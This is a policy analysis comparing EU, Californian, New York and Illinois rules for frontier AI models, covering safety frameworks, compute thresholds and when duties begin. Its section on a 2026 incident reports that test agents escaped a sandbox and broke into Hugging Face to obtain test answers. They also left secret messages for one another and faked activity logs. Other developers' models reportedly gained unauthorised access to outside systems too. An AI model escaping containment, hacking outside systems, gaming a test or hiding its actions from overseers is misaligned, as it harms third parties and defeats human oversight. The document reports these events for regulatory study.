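Signing the Code is voluntary. The European Commission's list of signatories includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Many of the smaller signatories will never build a model with systemic risk, so this chapter has no practical effect on them. No major Chinese developer is on the list. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code restricts innovation, as Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews.

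Meta's refusal to sign the Code does not release it from the AI Act. A company that has not signed must still meet every duty in Articles 53 and 55, but has to show by other adequate means that it complies. The Commission expects it to compare its own measures with those in the Code and explain the differences. Reuters notes that the company also lacks the legal certainty that signatories get. Such a company would probably still write something very like a safety framework, because it would need some document to show the AI Office. But the Commission could not treat the Code's deadlines as commitments the company had made.

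### California's SB 53

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047, and the law took effect in January 2026. Scott Wiener wrote both bills. In July 2025 he expanded SB 53 into a transparency bill based on the report by Bommasani and colleagues, according to his press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*.

SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Most of its duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. These developers must write, publish and follow a framework for managing "catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident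 must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

The framework must describe the company's approach to ten topics. These include how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies when a model reaches one, how it protects unreleased model weights, and how it uses outside assessors. Another topic is the risk from models the company uses internally, including the risk that a model gets around its oversight. The company must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

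By the time it releases a new model, the developer must also publish a transparency report. A large developer has to summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the involvement of outside evaluators. A smaller one only has to publish basic facts, such as the release date, the languages the model supports and its intended uses, and does not have to report anything about safety.

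Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Summaries are due every three months unless the company informs the office in writing of another reasonable schedule. The public cannot obtain them, and only officials with a specific need may read them. The duty is modest, but it gives the state some information about models that nobody outside the company can use. A company that made no assessment would have nothing to summarise, although it might then be breaking its own framework.

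Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they made the statements in good faith and on reasonable grounds.

SB 53's whistleblower rules protect an employee who tells the authorities, or a responsible person in the company, about a specific and substantial danger or a breach of the law. If the employee sues over retaliation and shows that the report contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway. These rules cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Late amendments narrowed this group, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*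 (Winshell, 2025). An engineer who trains models but has no safety role can still report a breach under California's general whistleblower law, but SB 53 doesn't protect that engineer for reporting a danger that breaks no rule.

The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53. That is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, and a far smaller share for the largest developers. The EU's ceiling for providers of general-purpose models is 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But a developer can owe a fine under SB 53 for publishing no framework, hiding an incident or breaking its own promises, even if nobody has been in danger. SB 1047 had no comparable fine for these breaches.

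### What survived from SB 1047

| Feature | SB 1047, final text | SB 53 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written safety plan | Protocol detailed enough for an outsider to check | Framework describing the developer's approach to ten topics | Kept, with looser requirements |
| Tests before release | Mandatory, with records that let others repeat them | Developer follows its own framework and publishes a summary | Weakened |
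| Reasonable care, and ban on release at unreasonable risk | Required | None | Dropped |
| Full shutdown | Developer must be able to stop every copy it controls | None | Dropped |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | Developer describes its use of outside assessors | Dropped |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours; theft of weights counts even without injury | Within 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency; theft counts only if it leads to death or injury | Mostly weakened |
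| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and some unpaid advisers | Employees with responsibility for safety risks | Weakened |
| Checks on customers of computing clusters | Required | None | Dropped |
| Largest fines | 10 percent, then 30 percent, of training computation cost, after harm or imminent danger | $1 million per violation, with no need for harm | Lower ceiling, but available earlier |
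| Risk from internal use | Assessment and safeguards before most internal uses | Framework covers it, and the state receives summaries | Weakened, with regular reports added |

The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* (2025) calls the law a "pared-down successor" to SB 1047 and notes that critics had attacked SB 1047's shutdown duty as technically infeasible. That criticism applied much more strongly to early drafts of SB 1047 than to its final text. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening of SB 53 to industry lobbying. CSIS reports that legislators added an audit duty to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before they passed the bill.

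SB 53 is also weaker than SB 1047 on access to redacted text. SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General demand the full text of a protocol. SB 53 makes the developer keep the unredacted version of its published documents for five years, but gives no official an express right to read it. The Attorney General would presumably have to obtain it in an investigation. In the EU, the AI Office sees the full framework, while the public may get only a summary. The EU's approach therefore helps the regulator more, while California's is more useful to researchers and journalists.

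SB 53 also has no general duty to keep risk at an acceptable level. Its findings say only that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care". If a developer has followed its framework and told the truth, the state cannot use SB 53 to challenge a release for being too dangerous, though a victim could still sue for negligence after a disaster.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and large frontier developers must register with the state by that date, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). SB 53 has no registration duty. RAISE gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), while California usually gives them 15 days.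 Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, as Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports. But legislators removed the first version's whistleblower protections.

Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, takes effect in 2027. It requires an independent third party to audit AI companies' safety practices, which no other American jurisdiction does, according to *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (Dunne, 2026). The same developers sell their models in California and New York, so an auditor hired for Illinois could find breaches that also matter in those states.

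Congress has not overridden these state laws, and in 2025 it dropped a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI legislation. The Trump administration still wants a federal law that overrides them, and it has set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

### Disclosure as a source of evidence

The main argument for starting with disclosure is that nobody yet knows enough to write better rules. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe an evidence dilemma in which AI changes so fast that an early rule may entrench methods that don't work, while waiting may leave society exposed to serious harm. They think SB 53 offers a way out. The companies have much of the expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them. Government bodies verify these claims, and legislators use what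 they learn to write the next law. The earlier report by Bommasani and colleagues called this approach "trust but verify".

In *Regulating the Frontier*, a report for the American Enterprise Institute, Bailey (2026) also considers mandatory transparency the right starting point, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. The EU's experience with harmonised standards supports this. If a legislature had listed required tests in 2023, the list would now suit models that hardly anyone uses.

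Disclosure is supposed to help legislators learn which safety tests fail. Suppose ten developers publish frameworks, and each uses a different test to decide whether a model can help with a cyberattack. Over two years, six models that passed their developers' tests are used in serious attacks, and five of them had passed the same kind of test, a written quiz about hacking. Legislators could then reject the quiz and require tests in which the model must break into a practice network. Without disclosure, they would not know which companies had relied on the quiz.

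For this to work, the law has to produce the right evidence, and SB 53 produces too little of it. Companies summarise their own tests in their transparency reports, so one company's "low risk" may not mean the same as another's. The law counts only grave events as critical safety incidents, mostly ones that involve death or injury. Near misses are more common and would teach regulators more, but developers usually don't have to report them. The Office of Emergency Services also doesn't have to start sharing what it receives, in anonymised annual reports, until January 2027.

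From 2027, the Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change SB 53's definitions of "frontier model" and "frontier developer". Only the Legislature can act on its advice, so evidence does not lead to a new rule automatically. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, an earlier version of the bill would have let the Attorney General make rules, but the final text replaced that power with these recommendations.

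The verification half of "trust but verify" is weaker still. Ziosi and colleagues write that the approach empowers government bodies to verify what companies say. But under SB 53, officials have no right to inspect a laboratory, test a model or order an audit. They can compare a company's documents, read reports from its staff and sue if they find a breach. Ziosi and colleagues also recommend a stronger system for evaluating models and better reporting of serious incidents, so they evidently don't think the present law is sufficient. Their argument supports the general approach more than the version California enacted.

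The law's first year offers a limited test. In September 2026, Newsom asked state agencies for advice on stricter rules. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cites among its reasons apparent attempts to make biological weapons with AI products, and AI agents that hacked other companies, sometimes undetected for months. Newsom also asked whether to widen the definition of a critical safety incident to cover recently reported cases in which developers lost control of their models, which suggests that the existing definition missed at least some of the events that alarmed him. Evidence did lead to proposals for stronger rules, but a good part of it probably came from sources other than SB 53's compulsory incident reports.

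### Low standards that a developer sets for itself

Critics of this design object that a company can promise very little and keep its promise. Suppose two developers, Alder and Birch, build equally capable models. Alder promises in its framework to withhold any model that raises novices' scores on a practical virology test by more than 10 percentage points. Birch promises to withhold a model only if it can guide a novice through every step of making a pandemic virus. Both models raise scores by 15 points, neither can guide a novice through every step, and both companies release their models.

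Alder has broken its framework and may owe up to $1 million, while Birch, whose model is just as dangerous, has complied with SB 53. The law punishes the more cautious company, and Alder's lawyers would have good reason to recommend a promise more like Birch's. As the law is worded, Alder could also relax its threshold the day before the release and publish the change up to 30 days later, as long as it did not mislead anyone in the meantime.

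Defenders of SB 53 can reply that the law at least makes Birch's low standard public. Previously, a developer could keep such a threshold secret or have none. Now competitors, journalists and Birch's own staff can compare the two documents, and legislators can cite Birch when they argue for a minimum standard. Publicity may also embarrass the company into improving.

Publicity alone has achieved little so far. CSIS cites a 2025 index by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, in which only three of seven firms reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as bioterrorism. In another tracker, which covered the safety commitments companies made in Seoul in 2024, only Anthropic did relatively well, with a B minus. Both assessments came out before SB 53 took effect, so they reflect voluntary promises that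 no fine enforced. Fines should make companies keep more of their commitments, but they give companies no reason to take on new ones.

The objection is weaker in the EU. Article 55 requires a provider to assess and reduce systemic risk whatever its framework says, so the AI Office could tell Birch that its threshold was too high. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) explains that since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself and request corrective measures. Because the Code refers to the state of the art, the AI Office could also cite Alder's stricter threshold as evidence of what a developer can do.

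Even so, Martino Lena points out that compliance still depends partly on the providers' own criteria. They decide what "safe" means, which evaluation counts as conclusive and when to stop testing, and they do not have to disclose that these were choices. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without prescribing them. This would make it much easier to compare Alder with Birch, but Birch could describe its threshold clearly and still keep it. The AI Office would still have to decide whether the threshold was acceptable, and defend that decision with evidence that comes largely from the industry.

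California has no official who can make that decision. State law sets no substantive standard that a frontier model must meet before release, according to Moses's *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (2026). This may change, because in November 2026 the governor's office recommended that the state, rather than the companies, set baseline standards and that independent testers verify compliance during training, development and deployment. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) adds that the state should be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Kuang had noted in September that the governor was reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed (*Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, 2026). His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to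 Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

The main drawback of gathering evidence first is delay. Moses notes that Californian laws usually take effect in the January after they pass, unless two thirds of legislators vote to treat a bill as urgent. An ordinary bill passed in 2027 would therefore bind developers from January 2028, more than three years after the veto of SB 1047. Developers may release several generations of models in that time, and that delay is hard to accept when a single failure could kill thousands of people.

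A state could shorten the wait by giving an agency the power to set minimum thresholds now and revise them every year. The agency could start with the strictest thresholds that several developers had already published and require everyone else to match them. Birch would then have to adopt something close to Alder's limit. Companies that expected this might publish weaker thresholds to keep the minimum low, so the agency would do better to set it early and to include thresholds that companies had published and since relaxed.

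## Which models are covered: purpose, audience or computing power

A law for frontier models needs a way to identify them. The EU's high-risk tier classifies systems by their intended purpose, and China's filing rules apply based on a service's ability to influence the public. SB 1047, SB 53 and the EU's systemic-risk duties mainly use training computation, which, according to the American think tank Third Way, is the most common way for a law to define a frontier model.

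Every frontier model has a training run, even if it has no stated purpose or public audience. But the computing power used in training measures the effort that went into a model, not what the model can do.

### The numbers

| Law and category | Training computation | Money | Who can change the FLOP figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, model with systemic risk | More than 10^25 FLOP | None | European Commission |
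| SB 1047, new model | More than 10^26 FLOP | Computation cost above $100 million | A state agency, from 2027 |
| SB 1047, fine-tuned version of a covered model | At least 3 × 10^25 FLOP of fine-tuning | Computation cost above $10 million | The same agency |
| SB 53, frontier developer | More than 10^26 FLOP | None | California Legislature |
| SB 53, large frontier developer | More than 10^26 FLOP | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year, including affiliates | California Legislature |

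The EU's computing threshold is only a presumption, because the category is meant to cover the most advanced models at any time and others with an equivalent impact, as the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* explains. For a model below the threshold, the Commission can consider criteria such as test results, the number of users and access to tools. Bommasani and colleagues note that 10,000 registered business users is one sign of such an impact, and that a scientific panel can alert the Commission to qualifying models below the threshold.

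SB 1047 covered a new model only if its training used more than 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million. These two thresholds match at a price of $1 per 10^18 FLOP. If that price halved, 10^26 FLOP would cost only $50 million, and a developer could use up to 2 × 10^26 FLOP without being covered. The amount of computing needed for coverage would thus have risen as computing became cheaper. This protected small companies, but a model is no less dangerous because its developer paid less to train it. The state agency could not have fixed this by lowering the FLOP threshold, because the California Legislature set the $100 million threshold in the bill and adjusted it only for inflation.

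### Estimating training computation

For a language model, a common rule of thumb is:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

When a model processes a token, each parameter takes part in roughly two operations, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more for each parameter. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for these the formula uses the number of active parameters.

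Training a model with 400 billion active parameters on 30 trillion tokens takes an estimated 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP. This is about seven times the EU threshold but 72 percent of California's, which is 10^26 FLOP. To pass California's threshold with a model of the same size, the developer would need about 42 trillion tokens.

The model could also cross the threshold after its main training run. SB 53 counts the computing power a developer later uses for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modifications, according to the definitions reproduced by the California Department of Technology. If the developer spent another 3 × 10^25 FLOP on reinforcement learning, the total would be 1.02 × 10^26 and SB 53 would apply.

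The developer can do this calculation precisely, but outsiders often can't, because many companies no longer publish the sizes of their models or datasets. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI training, infers the missing figures from benchmark scores where it can. When it tried this on models whose computation it knew, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. With an error of that size, an outsider's estimate for the model described above would fall between 3.3 × 10^25 and 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP. The EU's rules would clearly apply, but outsiders couldn't tell whether California's did.

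### How many models pass each line

Epoch AI's list, which runs to mid-2025, contains 33 publicly disclosed models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, and 22 more that might have reached that level. Only two had estimates above 10^26 FLOP: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26.

The numbers have grown since. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 (10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one) and more than 200 by 2030. The projection counts training runs rather than products, so DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 count as one model because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. A regulator that required a separate report for each release would receive more reports than the projected number of models.

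In the median scenario, the computing power used in the largest training runs grows 4.6-fold each year. At that rate, the gap between a fixed threshold and the largest runs grows tenfold every eighteen months. In late November 2026, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objected to a proposed American threshold of 10^25 FLOP because leading models now use about 10^27, a hundred times as much. He argued that the threshold would burden smaller companies and independent developers, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*.

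Sacks is right that such a threshold would include models well behind the frontier. But in 2025 the European Commission estimated that a training run of 10^25 FLOP costs tens of millions of euros, which nearly all independent developers can't afford. His objection will become stronger as the price falls.

A threshold of 10^25 FLOP covers far fewer products than China's audience test, which has applied to more than 1,200 generative AI services. Most of those services are presumably far from the frontier.

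### Four hard cases

The criteria give different answers for models that do not fit the usual pattern of one large training run followed by a public release:

| Case | Purpose (EU high-risk tier) | Audience (China) | Training computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model distilled from a large one | Only for a listed use | If the public can use it | Usually escapes |
| Model that gets more computation during use | Only for a listed use | If the public can use it | Extra computation does not count |
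| Open-weight model that someone else fine-tunes | Only for a listed use | If the public can use the new version | Fine-tuner usually escapes |
| Narrow biological model | Usually escapes | Usually escapes | Escapes at present sizes |

In distillation, a developer trains a small model on a larger model's answers, which gives it part of the larger model's ability at a fraction of the cost. A student model with 8 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens needs about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, a twentieth of the EU threshold. Recital 111 of the AI Act also counts the computation used to generate synthetic training data. If the 400-billion-parameter model wrote one trillion of those tokens, at about two operations per parameter per token, it would add 8 × 10^23 FLOP. The total of 1.3 × 10^24 would still be far below the threshold.

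Legislators could also count the training of the large model towards a distilled model's total, but then even a weak chatbot that had learned from a frontier model's answers would count as a frontier model. It would be better to extend a frontier developer's duties to any dangerous model it makes, whatever the size. California's legislators instead removed foundation models below the computing threshold from SB 53, according to a State Assembly analysis. The EU can cover a dangerous distilled model by designating it, but only if someone notices the danger.

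A model can also become more capable without further training if its user lets it reason for longer or try a task many times. For example, a model with a 2 percent chance of breaking into a computer system on each attempt has an 87 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. Bommasani and colleagues give the shift towards computation during use as one reason training FLOP is becoming a worse guide to risk. A threshold for computation during use would be hard to apply, because every customer uses a different amount. It's more practical to make developers test their models with as much computation as a determined attacker could afford.

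Fine-tuning an open-weight model takes even less computation. Training the 400-billion-parameter model on another billion tokens, which may be more than enough to remove its refusals, takes 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies a model generally becomes the provider of a new one only if it uses more than a third of the original training computation. For this model, a third is 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, or 10,000 times what the fine-tuning takes. SB 53 has a similar gap, because a developer counts as a "frontier developer" only if it has itself used, or intends to use, enough computing power to pass the threshold. Requiring a safety framework from everyone who fine-tunes a model at home would make little sense, so before publishing the weights, the original developer has to consider what others could easily do with them.

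A single computing threshold fails most clearly for biological models. Epoch AI looked for biological models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, the EU threshold, and found none. Evo 2, a DNA model that the Arc Institute and its partners released in 2025, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion DNA letters. The rule of thumb puts its training compute at about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a fifth of the threshold. A laboratory tool like this is also not on the EU's list of high-risk uses and is unlikely to sway public opinion.

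President Biden's 2023 executive order, since rescinded, set a separate threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of its threshold for other models. SB 53 and the EU's systemic-risk rules apply only to general-purpose models, so legislators would have to add biological models as a separate category, not just lower the threshold.

### Whether to regulate models or uses

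The best-known objection to computing thresholds is in the SB 1047 veto message. Newsom (2024) asked whether a law should depend on the cost and number of computations needed to develop a model or on the system's actual risks. He objected that the bill burdened harmless uses of large models and warned that smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous.

These complaints have opposite remedies. The legislature should extend the law if it misses dangerous small models, but narrow it or regulate particular uses instead if it burdens harmless uses of large ones.

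Suppose a hospital uses a frontier model to summarise meetings and a small model to decide which patients get a scan first. Under Newsom's approach, the small model would rightly get more scrutiny, as it does under the EU's high-risk tier, because its errors could kill someone. But the frontier model might be able to help a criminal break into the hospital's network, and a rule about summarising meetings would not reduce that risk.

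In reply to the veto, thezvi argued that a law that does not require companies to develop models safely can only restrict what people may do with unsafe ones, and that nobody can enforce those restrictions. The argument is overstated for hospitals and banks, which officials can inspect, but it is much more convincing for a criminal who has downloaded a model and runs it at home.

Newsom later signed SB 53, which uses the same 10^26 FLOP threshold as SB 1047. It also leaves out small specialised models and covers large ones regardless of the setting in which people use them. Its duties are much lighter, so he may have objected more to the burden of SB 1047 than to the way it selected models.

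*AI Safety Is Not a Model Property*, a 2024 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, also argues that the main defences against misuse belong outside the model, for instance in email filters. One of its examples is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into opening a harmful link. The text of the email may be ordinary, and the model that writes it may never process the page behind the link. A model that refused to write anything a criminal could use would be useless in an office.

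Narayanan and Kapoor are right about requests that look the same whether an honest person or a criminal makes them. Their argument is weaker for rare and dangerous abilities. Testers can measure whether a model finds unknown flaws in an operating system with a given set of tools and amount of time. The harm depends on who has access to the model and how quickly others repair the flaws, but a government would want to know about the ability regardless. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves recommend testing models to get early warning of new risks.

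Supporters of thresholds can accept most of these points, because a threshold only has to select models for examination, not measure how dangerous they are. An airport metal detector also responds to belts and keys, and a guard then checks for weapons. Bommasani and colleagues similarly advise against using training computation alone, and think it may work best as an easy-to-apply first filter for finding developers that deserve closer scrutiny.

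This is a good answer to the complaint about harmless large models, as long as the examination can clear them. In the EU, a provider can argue that its model poses no systemic risk. SB 1047 had no such exemption, so the developer of a harmless covered model would still have had to write a protocol, run tests and undergo an annual audit. These would have cost little compared with a training run of more than $100 million. The answer does not help with small models that the filter never selects.

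Covering the right company is also not enough if its duties are too narrow. SB 53 applies to OpenAI but did not cover the company's rogue AI hack, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Scott Wiener called that a mistake.

### Thresholds based on capability or on the developer

Bommasani and colleagues distinguish four kinds of threshold and advise legislators to choose the one that fits the purpose of the law. They also ask when a developer can know it has passed the threshold, how hard the quantity is to measure and whether outsiders can check it.

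| Basis | Example | When the developer knows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Revenue or number of employees | Before training | Can miss a small company with a powerful model |
| Cost | Training FLOP or spending | Before training, by estimate | Poor guide to risk |
| Capability | Score on a hacking test | After training | Experts disagree about the tests |
| Impact | Number of users | After release | Too late to prevent some harms |

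A capability threshold fits the purpose of a safety law best. If legislators fear cyberattacks, they can apply the law to any model that completes a certain share of realistic hacking tasks, whatever its size. But a developer has to test its model to find out whether the law applies, and one that ran no tests, or poor ones, could claim that it didn't. Bommasani and colleagues point out that an earlier AI rule in New York let companies decide for themselves whether it covered them, and that many did nothing as a result.

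A computing threshold can solve much of this problem. A law could require every developer that trains a model with more than 10^25 FLOP to run specified tests under outside supervision, and impose the heavier duties only on models that showed dangerous abilities. A developer could not then avoid those duties by failing to test for such abilities.

SB 53 sets a threshold based on the developer's revenue, to spare companies that cannot afford much compliance work. But revenue is a poor measure of what an AI company can afford. A start-up could raise $5 billion from investors and train a model with 10^27 FLOP, having sold nothing the year before. It would be a frontier developer but not a large one, so it would not have to write a safety framework. Bommasani and colleagues generally advise against thresholds based only on a company's size, because small organisations can build influential and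 potentially risky models. They give DeepSeek as an example.

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan suggested a better measure in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment. They would regulate companies rather than models, chosen by, for instance, their spending on AI research and development. This would include the start-up. A company's duties could also cover its distilled models and those it uses only internally, without a separate calculation for each. This approach would still miss an outsider who fine-tuned a published model, or a university group that built a dangerous biological model.

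Legislators will have to revise whatever measure they choose. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that a broad definition regulates fairly harmless models unnecessarily. In October 2025 the European Commission's research arm published six studies on regulating general-purpose models, including work on training computation and on a model's reach as a sign of systemic risk, according to MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025).

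Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology makes yearly recommendations on the law's definitions and must prefer definitions that developers can apply easily and early, and that outsiders can verify. These criteria favour thresholds based on FLOP or revenue over ones based on capability, because developers cannot measure a model's abilities until they have trained it, and the tests are complex and hard for outsiders to repeat. The department may therefore recommend a new numerical threshold when a second stage of testing would do more good.

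Raising the computing threshold as the frontier advances would keep the regulator's workload manageable, but it could exempt dangerous models. A model that can help someone make a pathogen does not become safer when a competitor trains another with a hundred times the computation. Society may adapt to some abilities, for example by repairing the software flaws that older models can find. Before raising the threshold, a regulator should test a sample of the models that would be exempted and check whether such defences exist.

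## When the duty begins: training, internal testing or public release

Even a law that covers the right models can apply too late. A developer may have a dangerous model for months before anyone outside the company can use it, and may never release it.

### Four starting points

A safety duty could begin when a developer starts training a model, tests it, lets its own staff use it or releases it to the public. Testing can be risky because testers often switch off a model's safeguards to find out what it can do. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. For instance, a company might let its engineers write software with a new model. GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its public release (Pistillo, *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, 2025).

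Stix and colleagues, most of whom work at Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, expect companies to use their most advanced systems internally first. They worry most about a company that uses a model to design and train its successors. A model that secretly pursued its own goals could use that position to gain resources without anyone noticing. They also think a company in the lead may release less to keep its advantage. A duty that begins on release might then never apply to that company's best model.

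Suppose a developer starts training a model on 1 January, tests it for dangerous abilities in April, gives it to its engineers in June and releases it in December. Its duties would begin as follows:

| Law | Start of training (January) | Internal testing (April) | Internal deployment (June) | Public release (December) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU high-risk rules | None | Mostly excluded | Apply if the company uses the system for a listed purpose | Conformity assessment first |
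| EU systemic-risk rules | Notification and framework, if the company plans a release | Risk assessment, if the company plans a release | Disputed if the model stays internal | Model report |
| China's filing of generative models | None | None | None | Acceptance by officials first |
| SB 1047 (never law) | Protocol, security and ability to shut down first | Protocol and incident reports | Assessment and safeguards first | Assessment and safeguards first |
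| SB 53 | Framework | Framework and narrow incident reports | Framework and summaries for the state | Transparency report |

The EU's duties can begin before training passes the computing threshold. If the developer knew on 1 January that training would pass it, it would have to notify the Commission by 15 January. If it had signed the Code of Practice, it would also have to complete its framework by 12 February. SB 53's framework requirement also covers a large developer that has started training, but the developer decides what it promises to do at each stage.

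China's filing rules apply last, because they exclude any model a company does not offer to the public, even one that can break into other companies' computers.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. It ran them as agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no direct internet access, and turned off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. The agents got out, worked out that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might have the test answers, and broke into its servers to get them. OpenAI had told them to hack, but not to attack a real company.

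In its account of the incident, OpenAI (2026) named one public model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and described a more capable, unreleased one. It later said this second model was a research prototype that it had never intended to release and had since deactivated.

The agents carried out about 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July, according to a Politico report quoted in *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a California Assembly background paper for a legislative hearing. A later investigation by METR found that agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. About 1,200 agents found the message board, and 700 joined the attack. OpenAI also found that the agents had used four accounts on four other online services.

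Hugging Face detected and stopped the break-in, then disclosed it on 16 July without knowing which model was responsible. OpenAI identified its own models as responsible five days later (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). OpenAI's security team had also noticed unusual activity, but Hugging Face had already begun containing the attack when the two companies got in touch.

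The public learned of the incident because the victim published what it knew and OpenAI then came forward. No law required OpenAI to tell the public, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. If the agents had broken into a company that kept quiet, the public might never have found out.

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed its own tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Meta and Google later disclosed incidents as well.

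### The EU's exclusion for research and testing

Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the provider places it on the market or puts it into service. Some lawyers think this exclusion covers the July test, as Constantin reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

Their argument is strongest for the prototype, which OpenAI had never sold and was only testing. Two other provisions support the argument. Article 2(1)(a) applies the Act to companies that put AI systems into service, but for general-purpose models it mentions only placing them on the market. Article 3(63) excludes unreleased research models from the definition of a general-purpose model.

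The argument is much weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, because the exclusion ends when a model reaches the market. OpenAI could reply that no customer could buy the version it tested, which had fewer refusals and no filters. But Article 55 requires providers to test models with systemic risk adversarially, and testers can hardly do that properly with every safeguard in place. It would be odd if the Act required this testing but didn't cover it when testers removed safeguards to do it thoroughly.

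Pistillo makes the fullest case that the Act can also cover models a company never releases, starting from Article 2(1). Under the Act, putting a system into service includes supplying it "for own use in the Union", so a company that gives its European staff an internal AI tool may be covered. The Act also applies to anyone in the EU who uses an AI system under their own authority, and to providers elsewhere if people use the system's output in the EU.

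These provisions concern AI systems, so Pistillo relies on Recital 97, one of the introductory paragraphs that explain the Act, to extend his argument to the models inside them. Under the recital, if a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model counts as placed on the market. A frontier developer would then owe the duties for general-purpose models if it connected an unreleased model to its code and computers so that the model could do useful work.

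A recital can help interpret a law but cannot override its articles. Recital 97 also contains an exception for models used in purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A company could claim this exception for a model that summarises staff meetings, but less easily for one that writes the code for the company's next product.

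Article 2(6) also exempts models and systems that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. Pistillo reads this exemption narrowly, because Recital 25 treats product-oriented research separately. He compares the AI Act with the EU's chemicals law, which defines scientific research as work under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year. The chemicals law puts research on a new product or a better production process in a different category. By analogy, a small model trained only to study deception would be exempt from the AI Act, but one that helps to improve the next commercial model would not.

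He recognises that the comparison has limits. CERN's particle collider is enormous but still scientific, and a discovery about how models work may end up in a product years later. In any case, Article 2(6) would not exempt GPT-5.6 Sol, because OpenAI sells it. Calling the other model a "research prototype" would not by itself exempt it either, because the exemption depends on why OpenAI built the model and how the company used it.

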